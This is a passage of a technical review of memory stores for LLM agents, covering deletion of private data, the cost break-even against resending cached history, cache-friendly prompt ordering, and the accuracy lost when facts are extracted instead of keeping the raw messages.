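In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted invented codes in chat histories and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. When the software deleted only the original messages, the agent still revealed about 20% of the codes from its summaries, the same share as with no deletion. The share fell to zero when the software deleted the summaries, rewrote them from the cleaned messages, or blanked out the codes. Real deletion requests will often be harder to carry out, because software can search for an exact code more easily than for a paraphrase of a private fact.

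Ameur and colleagues propose Linera, a method that encrypts each record with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the writer's prompt. Destroying the key of Alice's message therefore makes the fact, the summary and the profile entry unreadable without having to find these copies. In their test, an attacker with every file and all current keys recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera.

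The method also destroys records that have nothing to do with the deleted message except that the writer saw both. If users delete a random share p of their messages, a record written from f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

With p at 1%, 4% of records are lost if f is 4, and 73% if f is 130. The measured losses were close to this, at 3.8% for records written from four turns and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions. The agent can write new records from the surviving messages, but this takes more LLM calls. An in-context history has fewer copies to find, although a compaction summary or one of the agent's own replies may repeat the code.

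Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) warn in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that a persistent store can also carry malicious content from an email or document into later sessions. A team therefore needs rules for adding content to the store as well as removing it.

### What a separate store makes easier

A reason to accept this work is that people can manage a separate store directly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes external memory as state that software can inspect and constrain, which is much harder to do with knowledge in a model's weights.

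The memory stores described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* are folders of text files that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. A developer can correct a file without changing any conversation. Every edit creates a new version, so the team can see which session wrote a bad record and restore the earlier text. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests one read-only store for a whole organisation and a writable store for each user. With in-context history, every agent would need the shared material in its own prompt, and correcting an old message would invalidate the prompt cache from that point on.

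These controls need upkeep too. Anthropic's stores reject new files after 10,000, so someone has to condense or prune the existing ones. Deleting a file does not immediately delete its earlier versions, so a team that must erase personal data has to redact those separately. Stores that several agents share need permissions and a rule for conflicting edits. Labels that separate one customer's records from another's have to be reliable. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) announced that applications can set these labels themselves in Amazon's service, where previously only the LLM could assign them.

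These controls can be fast. In SuperLocalMemory, a write with access checks and an encrypted journal took a median of 17 milliseconds on a new store, while Mem0 typically needed ten seconds to write a session.

A team can have most of these benefits without an LLM writing the records. It can store raw messages in a database with permissions, logs and corrections, and search them with BM25, which needs no writer, extraction prompt or embedding service. Deletion is also simpler because there are no generated summaries to find. The model answering the question then has to tell old facts from new ones, which is much easier with dates. When Murshed kept every version of each fact and used plain embedding search, Qwen2.5-14B answered 55.8% of questions correctly without dates and 95.9% with the year beside each record. Those records were short template sentences with reliable years, and real conversations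 are messier, but software can date messages without calling an LLM.

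## When a memory store becomes cheaper than resending the history

The break-even point is the number of questions after which the total cost of a memory module, including writing its store, falls below that of resending the history.

### The break-even formula

Let W be the cost of writing the store and r the cost of answering one question from it. Let F be the cost of the first prompt that contains the full history, and c the cost of each later prompt, when the provider already has the history in its cache. After N questions, the module has cost W + N × r, and resending the history has cost F + (N − 1) × c. The module is cheaper once

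N > (W − F + c) / (c − r)

This holds only if c is larger than r. If an answer from the store costs as much as a cached prompt, the module never becomes cheaper than resending the history.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit supplied the numbers in their March 2026 study. They ran Mem0 on LongMemEval, with histories that averaged 101,601 tokens. Writing a store cost $0.0437 and answering from it cost $0.0013. The first full prompt cost $0.0265, and each later one would cost $0.0036 with a 90% discount on cached input. The formula then gives

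N > (0.0437 − 0.0265 + 0.0036) / (0.0036 − 0.0013) = 0.0208 / 0.0023

which is slightly more than 9, so Mem0 becomes cheaper at the tenth question.

| Questions | Total cost, Mem0 | Total cost, full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

At 20 questions Mem0 saves 26%, although its answers were much less accurate on this benchmark.

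The break-even point falls only slowly as the history gets longer, from 13 questions at 30,000 tokens to 10 at 100,000 and 9 at both 200,000 and 500,000. It levels off because the cost of writing the store and the cost of resending the history both grow in proportion to the history's length.

Mem0 retrieved 1,046 tokens per question on average. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, reading those retrieved tokens costs as much as resending a cached history of about 10,500 tokens. When the history is shorter than that, resending it costs less per question than reading the retrieved tokens, so Mem0 never breaks even.

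### If the cache expires or the prices change

The calculation assumes that every prompt after the first finds the history in the cache. If none does, c equals F, and the break-even point falls to 0.0437 / (0.0265 − 0.0013), or 1.7. Mem0 is then cheaper from the second question. A few misses are enough to make a difference:

| Later prompts that hit the cache | Average cost of a later prompt | Mem0 is cheaper from question |
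|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.0036 | 10 |
| 90% | $0.0059 | 6 |
| 50% | $0.0150 | 3 |
| 0% | $0.0265 | 2 |

The hit rate depends mainly on how long people wait between questions. Anthropic counts its five-minute cache lifetime from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes to generate, the user has about one minute left to ask the next question. With a one-hour lifetime, writing to the cache costs twice the normal input price. OpenAI offers a 12-hour minimum lifetime for 2.5 times the normal price, but reading the cache does not restart the 12 hours.

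Under newer prices, resending the full history stays cheaper for longer when people ask questions in quick succession. If GPT-5-mini's base prices stayed the same but the first prompt carried today's 25% surcharge for writing to the cache, Mem0 would break even at the seventh question with cached reads at 10% of the normal price. It would take about 13 questions at 5%, the rate on several recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, and more than 30 at 2.5%, the rate on Claude Fable 5.2.

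The price gap between the model that writes the store and the model that reads it can matter even more. Mem0's writer here was GPT-5-nano, which used 328,000 tokens per history, over three times the history's length. If Claude Fable 5.2 answered the questions, the first full prompt would cost $1.02, so a store written by GPT-5-nano for four cents would recover its cost at the first question. If Fable 5.2 also wrote the store and used as many tokens, writing would cost $5.29 and the break-even point would be about 360 questions. Mem0's cost advantage in this example therefore comes mostly from using a cheap writer, and it holds only if that writer's records are good enough.

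### Conversations that grow to 400 turns

The March calculation also assumes a fixed history, which Mem0 processes once before any questions arrive. In a continuing conversation, the module has to keep writing while the full history keeps growing. In *Total Recall at What Cost?*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) measured this in August. They had an LLM generate conversations of 15 to 400 turns, with 50 to 200 tokens per turn, and replayed them through three memory systems.

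Mem0 and Hindsight both process new messages in batches of ten and retrieve ten records. Hindsight also reflects on what it has stored. In the third system, Mastra Observational Memory, an "observer" model replaces the messages with written observations once they reach 30,000 tokens, and a "reflector" condenses the observations once they reach 40,000 tokens. The baselines were the full history and a rolling window of the last ten turns.

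gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B each served as both writer and reader, at low and medium reasoning effort. For the 400-turn conversations, the table gives the turn from which each system's total cost stayed below that of the full history.

| Model and reasoning effort | Tokens per turn | Mastra | Mem0 | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, low | 50 | 86 | 23 | 223 |
| Gemma 4, low | 200 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
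| Gemma 4, medium | 50 | 73 | 21 | 224 |
| Gemma 4, medium | 200 | 68 | 0 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 50 | 0 | 260 | never |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 200 | 0 | 82 | 356 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 50 | 62 | 342 | never |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 200 | 28 | 40 | never |

Memory stores usually broke even sooner when turns were longer, because longer turns make the full history grow faster but raise the cost of running Mem0 or Hindsight much less. The choice of model also had a large effect. Mem0 generated about 1.3 output tokens per input token with gpt-oss-20b, many of them reasoning tokens, but only about 0.55 with Gemma 4. The main provider of gpt-oss-20b charged four times as much for output as for input. Hindsight never broke even with either model in conversations of only 100 turns.

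Hindsight's "never" in the last row is probably wrong. Its bill of $0.869 covers 400 turns, but the full-history bill of $0.858 covers only 374 because a server error ended the run. The missing 26 turns would have added at least $0.07, even at the discounted rate for cached input, so Hindsight would probably have been cheaper by turn 400.

Mastra's zeros are also hard to explain. With 50 tokens per turn, the whole conversation is 20,000 tokens long, so it should never have reached the observer's threshold, and Mastra should have resent every message, as the full-history condition did. Yet with gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the full history cost 12.7 times as much as Mastra, the largest saving in the study. Resending this conversation takes about 4 million input tokens, which cost $0.30 at the normal price. Ignoring output, a thirteenth of that would cover about 800 input tokens per turn, or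 1,600 at the cached rate, while the average history was 10,000 tokens long. Mastra seems to have left most of the conversation out of the prompt in this setting, so the saving is little evidence of how well its observations work.

### Why the fitted cost model fails for memory systems

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also tried to predict the bill from the length of a conversation and the size of its messages. For each system and model setting, they fitted

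log(C + 1) = a + p × log(L + 1) + q × log(t + 1)

where C is the number of input tokens at turn t, L is the average length of a turn, and a is a constant. The exponents p and q give the growth rates. If q is 1, doubling the number of turns roughly doubles the cost of the next turn, and if q is 0, it changes nothing.

They then tested each fit by leaving out one combination of conversation length and turn length, fitting the formula to the others, and predicting the average cost of the one left out.

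| System | p (size of turns) | q (number of turns) | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.95–0.97 | 0.94–0.97 | 3–5% |
| Rolling window | 0.85–0.92 | 0.10–0.12 | 6–7% |
| Mem0 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.07–0.09 | 18–22% |
| Hindsight | 0.14–0.17 | 0.41–0.43 | 46–48% |
| Mastra | 0.61–0.79 | 0.23–0.36 | 41–69% |

The formula suits the two comparison conditions because their prompt lengths follow simple rules. A full-history prompt contains all t turns of L tokens each, and a rolling-window prompt contains at most ten turns. Hindsight's cost per turn grows with conversation length raised to the power of about 0.42, so doubling the length raises the cost of a turn by about a third.

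A memory system's cost also depends on what is in the store and when the system next processes it. Mastra's observer should first run around turn 150 with 200-token turns, but around turn 600 with 50-token turns, long after these conversations had ended. A smooth curve can't reproduce a cost that appears in only one of these cases. The number of facts in a conversation also affects the cost, and a token count doesn't measure that.

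Part of the gap in accuracy may come from the test, because Mem0 and Hindsight had only five combinations of lengths (the four extremes and the middle), while the comparison conditions had eight. When the test leaves out an extreme, the formula has to extrapolate from the other four combinations. Even so, scaling up a 15-turn trial would be an unreliable way to estimate a 400-turn bill, since Mem0 would have processed only one full batch of ten messages by then.

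### Cost per correct answer

A system may be cheap because it leaves out information needed to answer questions. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit therefore divided the cost of a conversation by the share of 665 LoCoMo questions that the system answered correctly. The table shows six of the twelve results.

| System and model setting | Correct | Cost, 100 turns of 100 tokens | Cost ÷ share correct | Cost, 400 turns of 200 tokens | Cost ÷ share correct |
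|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastra, gpt-oss-20b low | 36.1% | $0.010 | 0.028 | $0.100 | 0.278 |
| Mem0, Gemma 4 medium | 51.6% | $0.019 | 0.037 | $0.167 | 0.325 |
| Mastra, Gemma 4 medium | 50.2% | $0.031 | 0.062 | $0.344 | 0.684 |
| Hindsight, Gemma 4 medium | 49.8% | $0.052 | 0.104 | $0.270 | 0.542 |
| Mem0, gpt-oss-20b medium | 21.4% | $0.065 | 0.305 | $0.469 | 2.190 |
| Hindsight, gpt-oss-20b medium | 54.1% | $0.243 | 0.450 | $0.869 | 1.607 |

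The ratio is useful for ranking systems, but it isn't the price of one correct answer, because the costs come from the generated conversations and the accuracy from LoCoMo. Mastra also ranks first by this ratio in a setting where nearly two thirds of its answers were wrong. A company whose mistakes are expensive would do better to set a minimum accuracy first and then compare prices.

Hindsight looks better in long conversations. Its cost rose three- to fivefold from the shorter case to the longer one, while the costs of Mem0 and Mastra rose seven- to elevenfold. But comparisons between Hindsight's rows are unreliable because a configuration error made gpt-oss-20b write its store in every setting. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also do not report accuracy for the full history, so their results do not establish whether any of the three systems offered better value than resending everything.

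### How caching affected the August results

The break-even turns depend heavily on the cost of resending the full history, and the discounts on cached input were much smaller than those available for the main commercial models. For gpt-oss-20b, the main provider charged half price for cached input, and the two backup providers listed no discount. None of the three Gemma 4 providers offered a discount.

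The gpt-oss-20b bill suggests that even the half-price cached rate applied to only part of the input. If the history grows by 200 tokens per turn, resending it every turn up to turn 374 takes 14 million input tokens in total. These would cost $1.05 at the normal price and $0.53 at the cached price, before any output. The reported cost is $0.858, which a mixture of cache hits and misses would explain, although turns slightly shorter than 200 tokens would also lower the bill.

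A larger discount on cached tokens could remove much of Mem0's cost advantage. With Gemma 4, resending a 400-turn conversation of 200-token turns costs about $1.12 in input. If the provider charged 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens and 125% for writing new ones to the cache, the same input would cost $0.12. Mem0's total cost in that setting, including the answers, was $0.17. Adding the cost of answers to the full-history total would bring the two close together, whereas the study found Mem0 cheaper from the first turn.

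Suppose each turn adds m tokens to the history and a module has a constant cost per turn equal to that of 30m input tokens, roughly Mem0's rate in this example. If we ignore output from the full-history condition, the module breaks even after about 60 turns when the history gets no discount, and after about 577 with the discount above.

### How retrieved records can spoil the cache

Reading from a store can cost more than the price of the retrieved text, which is all the calculations so far have included. Many agents also keep the current conversation in the prompt, and inserting records can make that conversation more expensive to process. If new records appear near the top at every turn, the reusable prefix ends there, and the model has to process everything after them again.

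Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions, 50,000 tokens of current conversation and 1,000 tokens of newly retrieved records. An ordinary input token costs one unit and a cached one costs a tenth of a unit. The table excludes the new question and any charge for writing to the cache.

| Order in the prompt | Tokens read from the cache | Tokens at full price | Cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
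| Instructions, records, conversation | 2,000 | 51,000 | 51,200 |
| Instructions, conversation, records | 52,000 | 1,000 | 6,200 |

The same 1,000 tokens of memory make the prompt eight times as expensive when they come first. Putting them first can also undo the saving in the March example. If 10,000 tokens of current conversation followed the records, the lost cache discounts would add about $0.0023 per question, raising the cost of an answer from Mem0 to about $0.0036. A cached prompt with the full history costs the same, so there would be almost no saving left to recover Mem0's write cost.

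Retrieving the same records again may not help if their order changes. In *InferScale*, Li and Pandey (2026) give the example of two prompts with facts ordered [A, B, C] and [A, C, B], which share only A as a prefix. Sorting the facts helps when the set stays the same, but a new fact near the start still shifts the ones after it.

In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to put stable instructions first and changing content at the end, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, follows the same order. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, Claude Code reads its main memory files only once, when a session starts. If someone edits one of these files during the session, the cache stays valid, but the agent keeps using the old version until a restart, a reset or a compaction. Claude Code adds later notices, such as a warning that a source file has changed, to the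 end of the conversation.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much it costs when the start of a prompt changes between calls. They gave research agents a 10,000-token system prompt and ran 40 sessions in each condition. In the baseline, a new identifier at the start of the prompt broke the cache at every call. Moving the identifier to the end of the system prompt cut the total bill by 81% with GPT-5.2, 79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% with GPT-4o and 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The identifier stood in for a changing timestamp or user detail, and a memory record in the same place would have had the same effect on the cache.

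In their experiment, caching the rest of the conversation as well made little further difference to cost because the system prompt was so large. An agent with a long history and short instructions would miss out on far more savings by caching only the instructions.

Placing retrieved records late in the prompt solves most of the problem. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) puts memory after the system prompt and past actions, just before the question. The software can remove the records after the answer, and the text before them will still match the cache at the next turn. The records are charged at full price each time, which is acceptable if there are few of them. Leaving them in the conversation makes them cheap to reread, but they accumulate, and some will become outdated.

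The other solution is a summary that changes rarely. Barnes (2026), in *Observational Memory*, presents this as the main difference between Mastra and systems that insert new records at every turn. According to Mastra's *Announcing Observational Memory*, until the observer runs, the prompt only grows. The observer then adds new observations after the old ones, so the cache still covers the earlier part, and only the reflector's rewriting invalidates the whole cache. This is the developer's description, and the pages give no measured cache hit rates.

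Rewriting a summary has its own break-even point. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a production system in which replacing 12 turns with one sentence cut the cache hit rate from 100% to 25% for one turn before it recovered. According to the paper, saving 10 kilobytes is a net loss if it invalidates a 100,000-token prefix, unless the agent continues for long enough. At about four characters per token, 10 kilobytes is 2,500 tokens, which saves 250 units per turn at the cached rate. Writing the prefix to the cache again costs 115,000 units more than reading it, so the agent would need about 460 more turns to break even.

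A team that runs its own model can also load saved KV caches, as MemOS does. Li and Pandey's InferScale saves a cache for each fact and loads the caches in whatever order the search returns the facts. With 50 facts and Llama-3.1-8B, it produced the first output token in 55 milliseconds, compared with 117 for Mem0. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.3%, because the model had not processed the facts together. Customers of a hosted API generally don't have this option, so the order of the prompt matters more for them.

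It is still unclear how much memory modules lose in practice. *Total Cost of Agency* (2026), a study of the token cost of inserted memory, describes caching as the most plausible way to reduce that cost but reports no cache hit rates.

### Spreading the cost over many questions

Lei, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryCPT*, calculate how quickly the cost per question falls as a store answers more of them. In their system, a small trained model builds the store and then summarises the search results for a larger model. The cost per question after n questions is

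construction cost / n + cost of answering

On their LoCoMo test data, construction cost $0.0254 and each answer cost $0.00035.

| Questions | Cost per question | Share due to construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0258 | 99% |
| 5 | $0.0054 | 94% |
| 10 | $0.0029 | 88% |
| 50 | $0.00085 | 59% |
| 100 | $0.00060 | 42% |
| 314 | $0.00043 | 20% |
| No limit | $0.00035 | 0% |

Most of the saving comes from the first few questions. Going from one question to ten cuts the cost per question by 89%, while going from 100 to 314 cuts it by only 28%. Construction can therefore look almost free on a benchmark with hundreds of questions, but a user who asks five would pay nearly 13 times the headline figure per question. Lei and colleagues use the lowest figure, which excludes construction, when they describe MemoryCPT as seven times cheaper than BudgetMem, another trained system. With construction included,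 it is 5.6 times cheaper.

Nearly all of the $0.00035 cost of answering comes from the summariser reading about 8,400 tokens of search results, which it reduces to a summary of about eight tokens. Without memory, the larger model reads a shortened history of about 11,000 tokens for $0.00111. MemoryCPT therefore reads about three quarters as much text, and most of its saving comes from using a model that costs $0.04 per million input tokens instead of $0.10.

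At those prices, MemoryCPT would become cheaper than the baseline after about 34 questions. If the baseline's history were cached at a tenth of the normal price, the baseline would cost about $0.00011 per question and MemoryCPT would never become cheaper. These figures exclude the cost of training the small model.

### What to measure before choosing

A team can calculate its own break-even point by logging a few quantities on real conversations.

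| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Questions per history | Count how many questions each user asks before leaving, including users who ask only one |
| Cost of writing | Add up input, output and reasoning tokens for every write and later revision |
| Cost of reading | Count retrieved tokens, any LLM calls during the search, and the answer |
| Cache hit rate | Compare the cached and newly written tokens that the provider reports for each call |
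| Position of the records | Count the tokens that come after the first changed record |
| Growth | Repeat the measurements at several conversation lengths, including the longest one expected |
| Fixed costs | Add databases, hosting and staff time, which the token prices leave out |

The average number of questions per user can be misleading. If 90 users ask one question each and ten users ask 100 each, the average is about 11, just above the break-even point in the March example. Building a store for every user would lose money on the 90 who ask only one question. A team that keeps the original messages could resend the history at first and build a store only for users who come back often enough.

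## What memory stores lose and preserve

The break-even calculation assumes that an answer from a memory module is as good as one from the full history. In the March study that supplied the prices, the two differed widely in quality. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit had GPT-5-mini answer the same questions from 20 Mem0 records and from the whole conversation. They also gave the whole conversation to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

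| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini with Mem0 (% correct) | GPT-5-mini, full context | GPT-OSS-120B, full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| LongMemEval | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

The 589 questions in PersonaMem v2 test whether replies stay consistent with a user's habits and preferences. Mem0 came closest to full context on this benchmark, probably because a lasting preference is easy to write down as one short fact.

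If we account for the accuracy gap by comparing cost per correct answer, using the LongMemEval scores, Mem0 becomes cheaper at about the 36th question instead of the tenth. This assumes that accuracy stays the same as one user asks more questions, which LongMemEval doesn't test.

The judge's possible bias toward its own output would not explain the gap, because GPT-5-mini wrote the answers in both main conditions. The choice of model for extracting facts might explain some of it. GPT-5-nano did this at low reasoning effort, and a stronger model might have kept more of the facts needed to answer the questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored close to Mem0 on LongMemEval, but this is not evidence that the two methods are equally good, because a weaker reader used one and a stronger reader used the other.

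### Writing before the question is known

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit report that Mem0's stores averaged 2,909 tokens for a history of about 101,600 tokens, a ratio of 35 to 1. But their count of embedded tokens implies an average of about 3,700, or 28 to 1. Some of this reduction is harmless because conversations contain greetings and repetition. Any further reduction has to leave out details, so different histories can produce the same records.

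One LongMemEval question is how many days passed between the user's visit to the Museum of Modern Art and an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. GPT-5-mini correctly answered seven when it had the full history. Mem0 had stored "Interested in art-themed day trips" without the dates, and the answer from memory was zero. Visits six days apart could have produced the same record, so no model could reliably work out the answer from it. The record would have been well suited to a question about ideas for the weekend.

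A memory module has to choose what to store by predicting what users will ask later. *MemReader* (2026), a paper on small extraction models, describes this task as selective compression based on future usefulness, not coverage of the whole input. The extraction prompt in *PSD* (2026) is a typical example. It allows at most five memories per conversation segment, with three or four preferred, and excludes greetings, most questions and metadata such as the date of the conversation. But if a user says "I went to the museum today", that date may be the only record of when the visit took place.

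A memory store with a fixed size limit loses more as the history grows. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini keep notes of up to 4,096 tokens on about 50 chat sessions, reorganising the notes after each session. Using these notes, the model correctly answered 58.6% of questions about a single statement by the user, but one of 30 questions that required combining information from several sessions.

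### Extracted facts against the original text

Comparing Mem0 with the full history changes two things at once, because the answering model gets text that is both rewritten and much shorter. In *Fidelity Before Structure*, An (2026) kept the search step in both conditions and changed only what was stored. One store held the original conversation in 512-character chunks. The other held records that GPT-4o-mini had extracted, such as facts, decisions and events, each with a short supporting quotation. GPT-4o then answered from the 15 highest-ranked items.

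| Contents of the store | LoCoMo, 699 questions (% correct) | LongMemEval, 500 questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chunks | 43.9 | 67.4 |
| Original chunks and extracted records | 42.5 | 64.6 |
| Extracted records | 28.0 | 45.4 |
| Extracted records, up to 60 per question | 29.2 | 47.4 |

Chunks are longer than records, so the chunk condition gave the reader nearly twice as much text. Raising the limit to 60 records removed most of that difference in length but recovered only one or two points. Adding records to the chunks caused no significant loss, so the harm came from replacing the original text with records. An had built the extraction system, which makes the negative result more convincing.

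Part of the gap came from the size of the records rather than their wording. An stored single sentences verbatim, which are about as short as the extracted records. These sentences scored 5.7 points higher than the records but still below the chunks. A sentence stored without the surrounding text can lose the name or date needed to understand it.

Extraction outperformed chunks in one of An's tests. An planted facts in artificial conversations, each fitting one of the extractor's record types, then asked questions that combined two or three of these facts. The extracted records had a pass rate of 81.0%, compared with about 25% for the chunks. A business's conversations may resemble this test more than LoCoMo if its users mostly state orders or appointments in a predictable form.

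Other studies agree that cheap extraction loses too much. *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026) reports a test of "fact slots", in which an 8-billion-parameter model kept the latest value of each fact. Slots were the weakest memory method on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The small model was a large part of the problem, since using a 70-billion-parameter model to write the slots raised their score by 29.2 points. But the whole system then cost 1.8 times as much as full context, so the store no longer saved money.

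Zhou and colleagues, who also compared the running costs of eight memory systems, changed what one of those systems, LightMem, stored.

| What LightMem stored | LoCoMo (F1) | LongMemEval (% of answers containing the reference) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original messages | 38.9 | 26.0 |
| The same messages without filler words | 38.6 | 10.7 |
| A summary of each session | 15.6 | 11.7 |

Removing filler words hardly affected the LoCoMo score but cut the LongMemEval score by more than half, so testing on LoCoMo alone would have made this compression look safe. Zhou and colleagues also tried two extraction modes in MemOS. On LoCoMo, the finer mode scored 5.0 F1 and the faster mode 40.8, but on LongMemEval the finer mode scored slightly higher. Because the finer mode did so badly on only one benchmark, the low score looks more like a fault in the setup than a loss of detail.

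Raw text also needs a good search method. Some systems represent a whole session by one embedding, which can hide a single relevant message. Suppose a ten-message session contains one message with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and nine with 0.1. The session's average similarity is 0.18, so it ranks below a session in which every message scores 0.3. *Back to Basics* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each session by its best message instead. A language model then removes the irrelevant parts of the top three sessions before GPT-4o-mini answers.

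Their method reached an F1 of 22.7 on LoCoMo, compared with 14.7 for A-Mem and 12.2 for the full history. Scoring by the best message raised F1 from 15.8 to 19.6, and removing irrelevant text added the rest. The method needs no LLM to store messages, but it needs an extra LLM call for every question. On Long-MT-Bench+, another conversation benchmark, it had the highest F1, but an LLM judge gave it 64.2%, below A-Mem at 65.7% and the full history at 67.4%.

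### Facts that the search fails to find

When a store gives a wrong answer, the writer may have discarded the fact or the search may have missed it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhou and colleagues above, separated these causes in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* They first compared six memory systems with a search over single raw messages, using Qwen3-30B as both writer and reader. They ran the comparison on BEAM-100K, which has 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens with 20 questions each.

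| System | What it stores | LongMemEval (%) | BEAM-100K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw message search | Original messages | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| LightMem | Facts | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| HyperMem | Topics, episodes and facts | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Mem0 | Facts | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| MemoryBank | Original exchanges and summaries | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| A-Mem | Original messages with annotations | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| SimpleMem | Short facts | 46.4 | 29.0 |
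| Full context | Nothing | 22.2 | 24.4 |

BEAM labels the messages that support each answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues used these labels to give the reader model exactly the records derived from those messages, which ruled out retrieval errors. MemoryBank and A-Mem then performed almost as well as the raw messages, while the other four systems performed well below them. Only MemoryBank and A-Mem keep the original wording, which fits An's result.

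However, MemoryBank and A-Mem scored 21 to 22 points lower with the best real search than with perfect retrieval, and raw messages lost about as much. A-Mem's main problem is therefore search, while better search would leave much of Mem0's gap in place. An found both kinds of failure in one system. Of 58 questions answered from chunks but not from extracted records, 17 concerned facts missing from every record. For another 23, the fact survived only in a field of raw context, and the extractor had not made it a separate record.

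Keyword search also struggles with questions that need several messages. *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* reports that BM25 found only about 13% of the supporting messages for LoCoMo's 281 multi-hop questions. On LongMemEval questions about dates, several sessions or missing information, BM25 scored 10.2 points below full context. Adding fact slots to BM25 narrowed the gap enough that the remaining difference could be due to chance. Extracted facts can therefore usefully supplement the raw text, even if they are a poor replacement for it.

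### Dates and distant evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested systems on questions about time and questions about facts that had changed. The table shows six of the 13 conditions.

| Condition | LoCoMo, dates (F1) | LongMemEval, dates (% containing the reference) | LongMemEval, changed facts (% containing the reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 26.9 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| Embedding search | 7.9 | 10.7 | 20.0 |
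| Mem0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| MemOS | 28.0 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| Cognee | 28.1 | 18.7 | 37.8 |
| Zep | 18.1 | 13.3 | 44.4 |

On LoCoMo's date questions, only Cognee and MemOS scored higher than keeping the full history in context, and by about one point. The scores are low partly because answers are graded by word matching, which penalises a correct date written in another format.

Zhou and colleagues also grouped LoCoMo questions by the number of sessions between the earliest supporting message and the end of the conversation. As this gap widened, the F1 of embedding search fell from 37.1 to 7.4. Cognee, MemOS and MemoryOS scored well above embedding search at the longer gaps. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how these systems connect old facts to people, events or summaries.

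The fall is probably due at least partly to harder questions in the distant groups, because a question that needs evidence from several sessions is more likely to have at least one piece far back. Age alone is unlikely to explain it, since cosine similarity does not depend on a message's age. Zhou and colleagues found that A-Mem's top ten search results included the needed messages for 85.9% of questions. Its links and annotations may help to collect scattered evidence, even though its final answers are often wrong.

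### Facts that change

An old fact can match a question better than the current one. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who first states a personal best of 27:12 for five kilometres and later mentions beating a "PB of 25:50" in passing. A search for the runner's best time returns the older message because it states the value plainly. The problem is harder when the old and new statements differ only in the value, as with two addresses for the same server. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) points out that a similarity search has no representation of time, so its scores don't show which statement is current.

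Overwriting the old value avoids this if the writer always detects the change. In the March study, Mem0 stored that a user attended yoga twice a week but did not record a later increase to three times. A writer can also delete facts it should keep. In Murshed's test in which a smaller model removed facts about unrelated people, the search results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts.

Murshed also found that a model added facts nobody had stated. When GLM-4.6 maintained the LangMem store, a quarter of the top-ranked memories named a year after 2020, beyond the period the test covered. One listed a team that the cyclist Peter Sagan joined later, which was true but came from the model's training, not the input. For 36.7% of the questions, the reader model then gave an answer that was neither the old value nor the expected one. If an application needs to know what a particular user said,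 a store can therefore mislead even when every record is correct.

Rewriting memories more often does not solve these problems. *AtomMem* (2026) compares a rule that rewrites a fact whenever new information concerns the same item with one that rewrites it only after a logical conflict. The narrower rule scored better on every measure, with 301 rewrites against 959. *AMBER* (2026) reports that, among web agents that repeatedly overwrite a short memory, only 7.5% still had an error message in memory after three steps, and 0.8% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their memory.

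Correcting a stored fact does not update the conclusions that the agent has already drawn from it and stored. For example, if a user says they are allergic to peanuts, the agent might store "avoid the Thai restaurant", and that advice would remain after the user corrects the allergy to sesame. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) describes a test in which only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. An LLM that noted the main support for each conclusion recorded about half of all the dependencies, but these covered 95 to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair. The LLM would have to make these notes before the correction arrives.

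A safer design keeps old values and marks the current one. MoM stores each fact's current value, along with the values it replaced and their sources, so the software can undo a mistaken update. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* proposes a fixed rule that needs no LLM. The software retires an old fact when a new one has the same subject and relation but a different value. This would work for a home address, but for a relation such as "likes", it could retire tea when the user mentions liking coffee, unless the software knows which relations allow several values.

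Changed facts ought to be the strongest case for a maintained store, but most of the comparisons favour raw text.

| Study | Questions about changed facts | Raw passages (% correct) | Extracted memory (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* | 72 | 73.6 | 37.5 |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues, best system of each kind | 72 | 88.9 | 79.2 |
| An | 72 | 77.8 | 69.4 |

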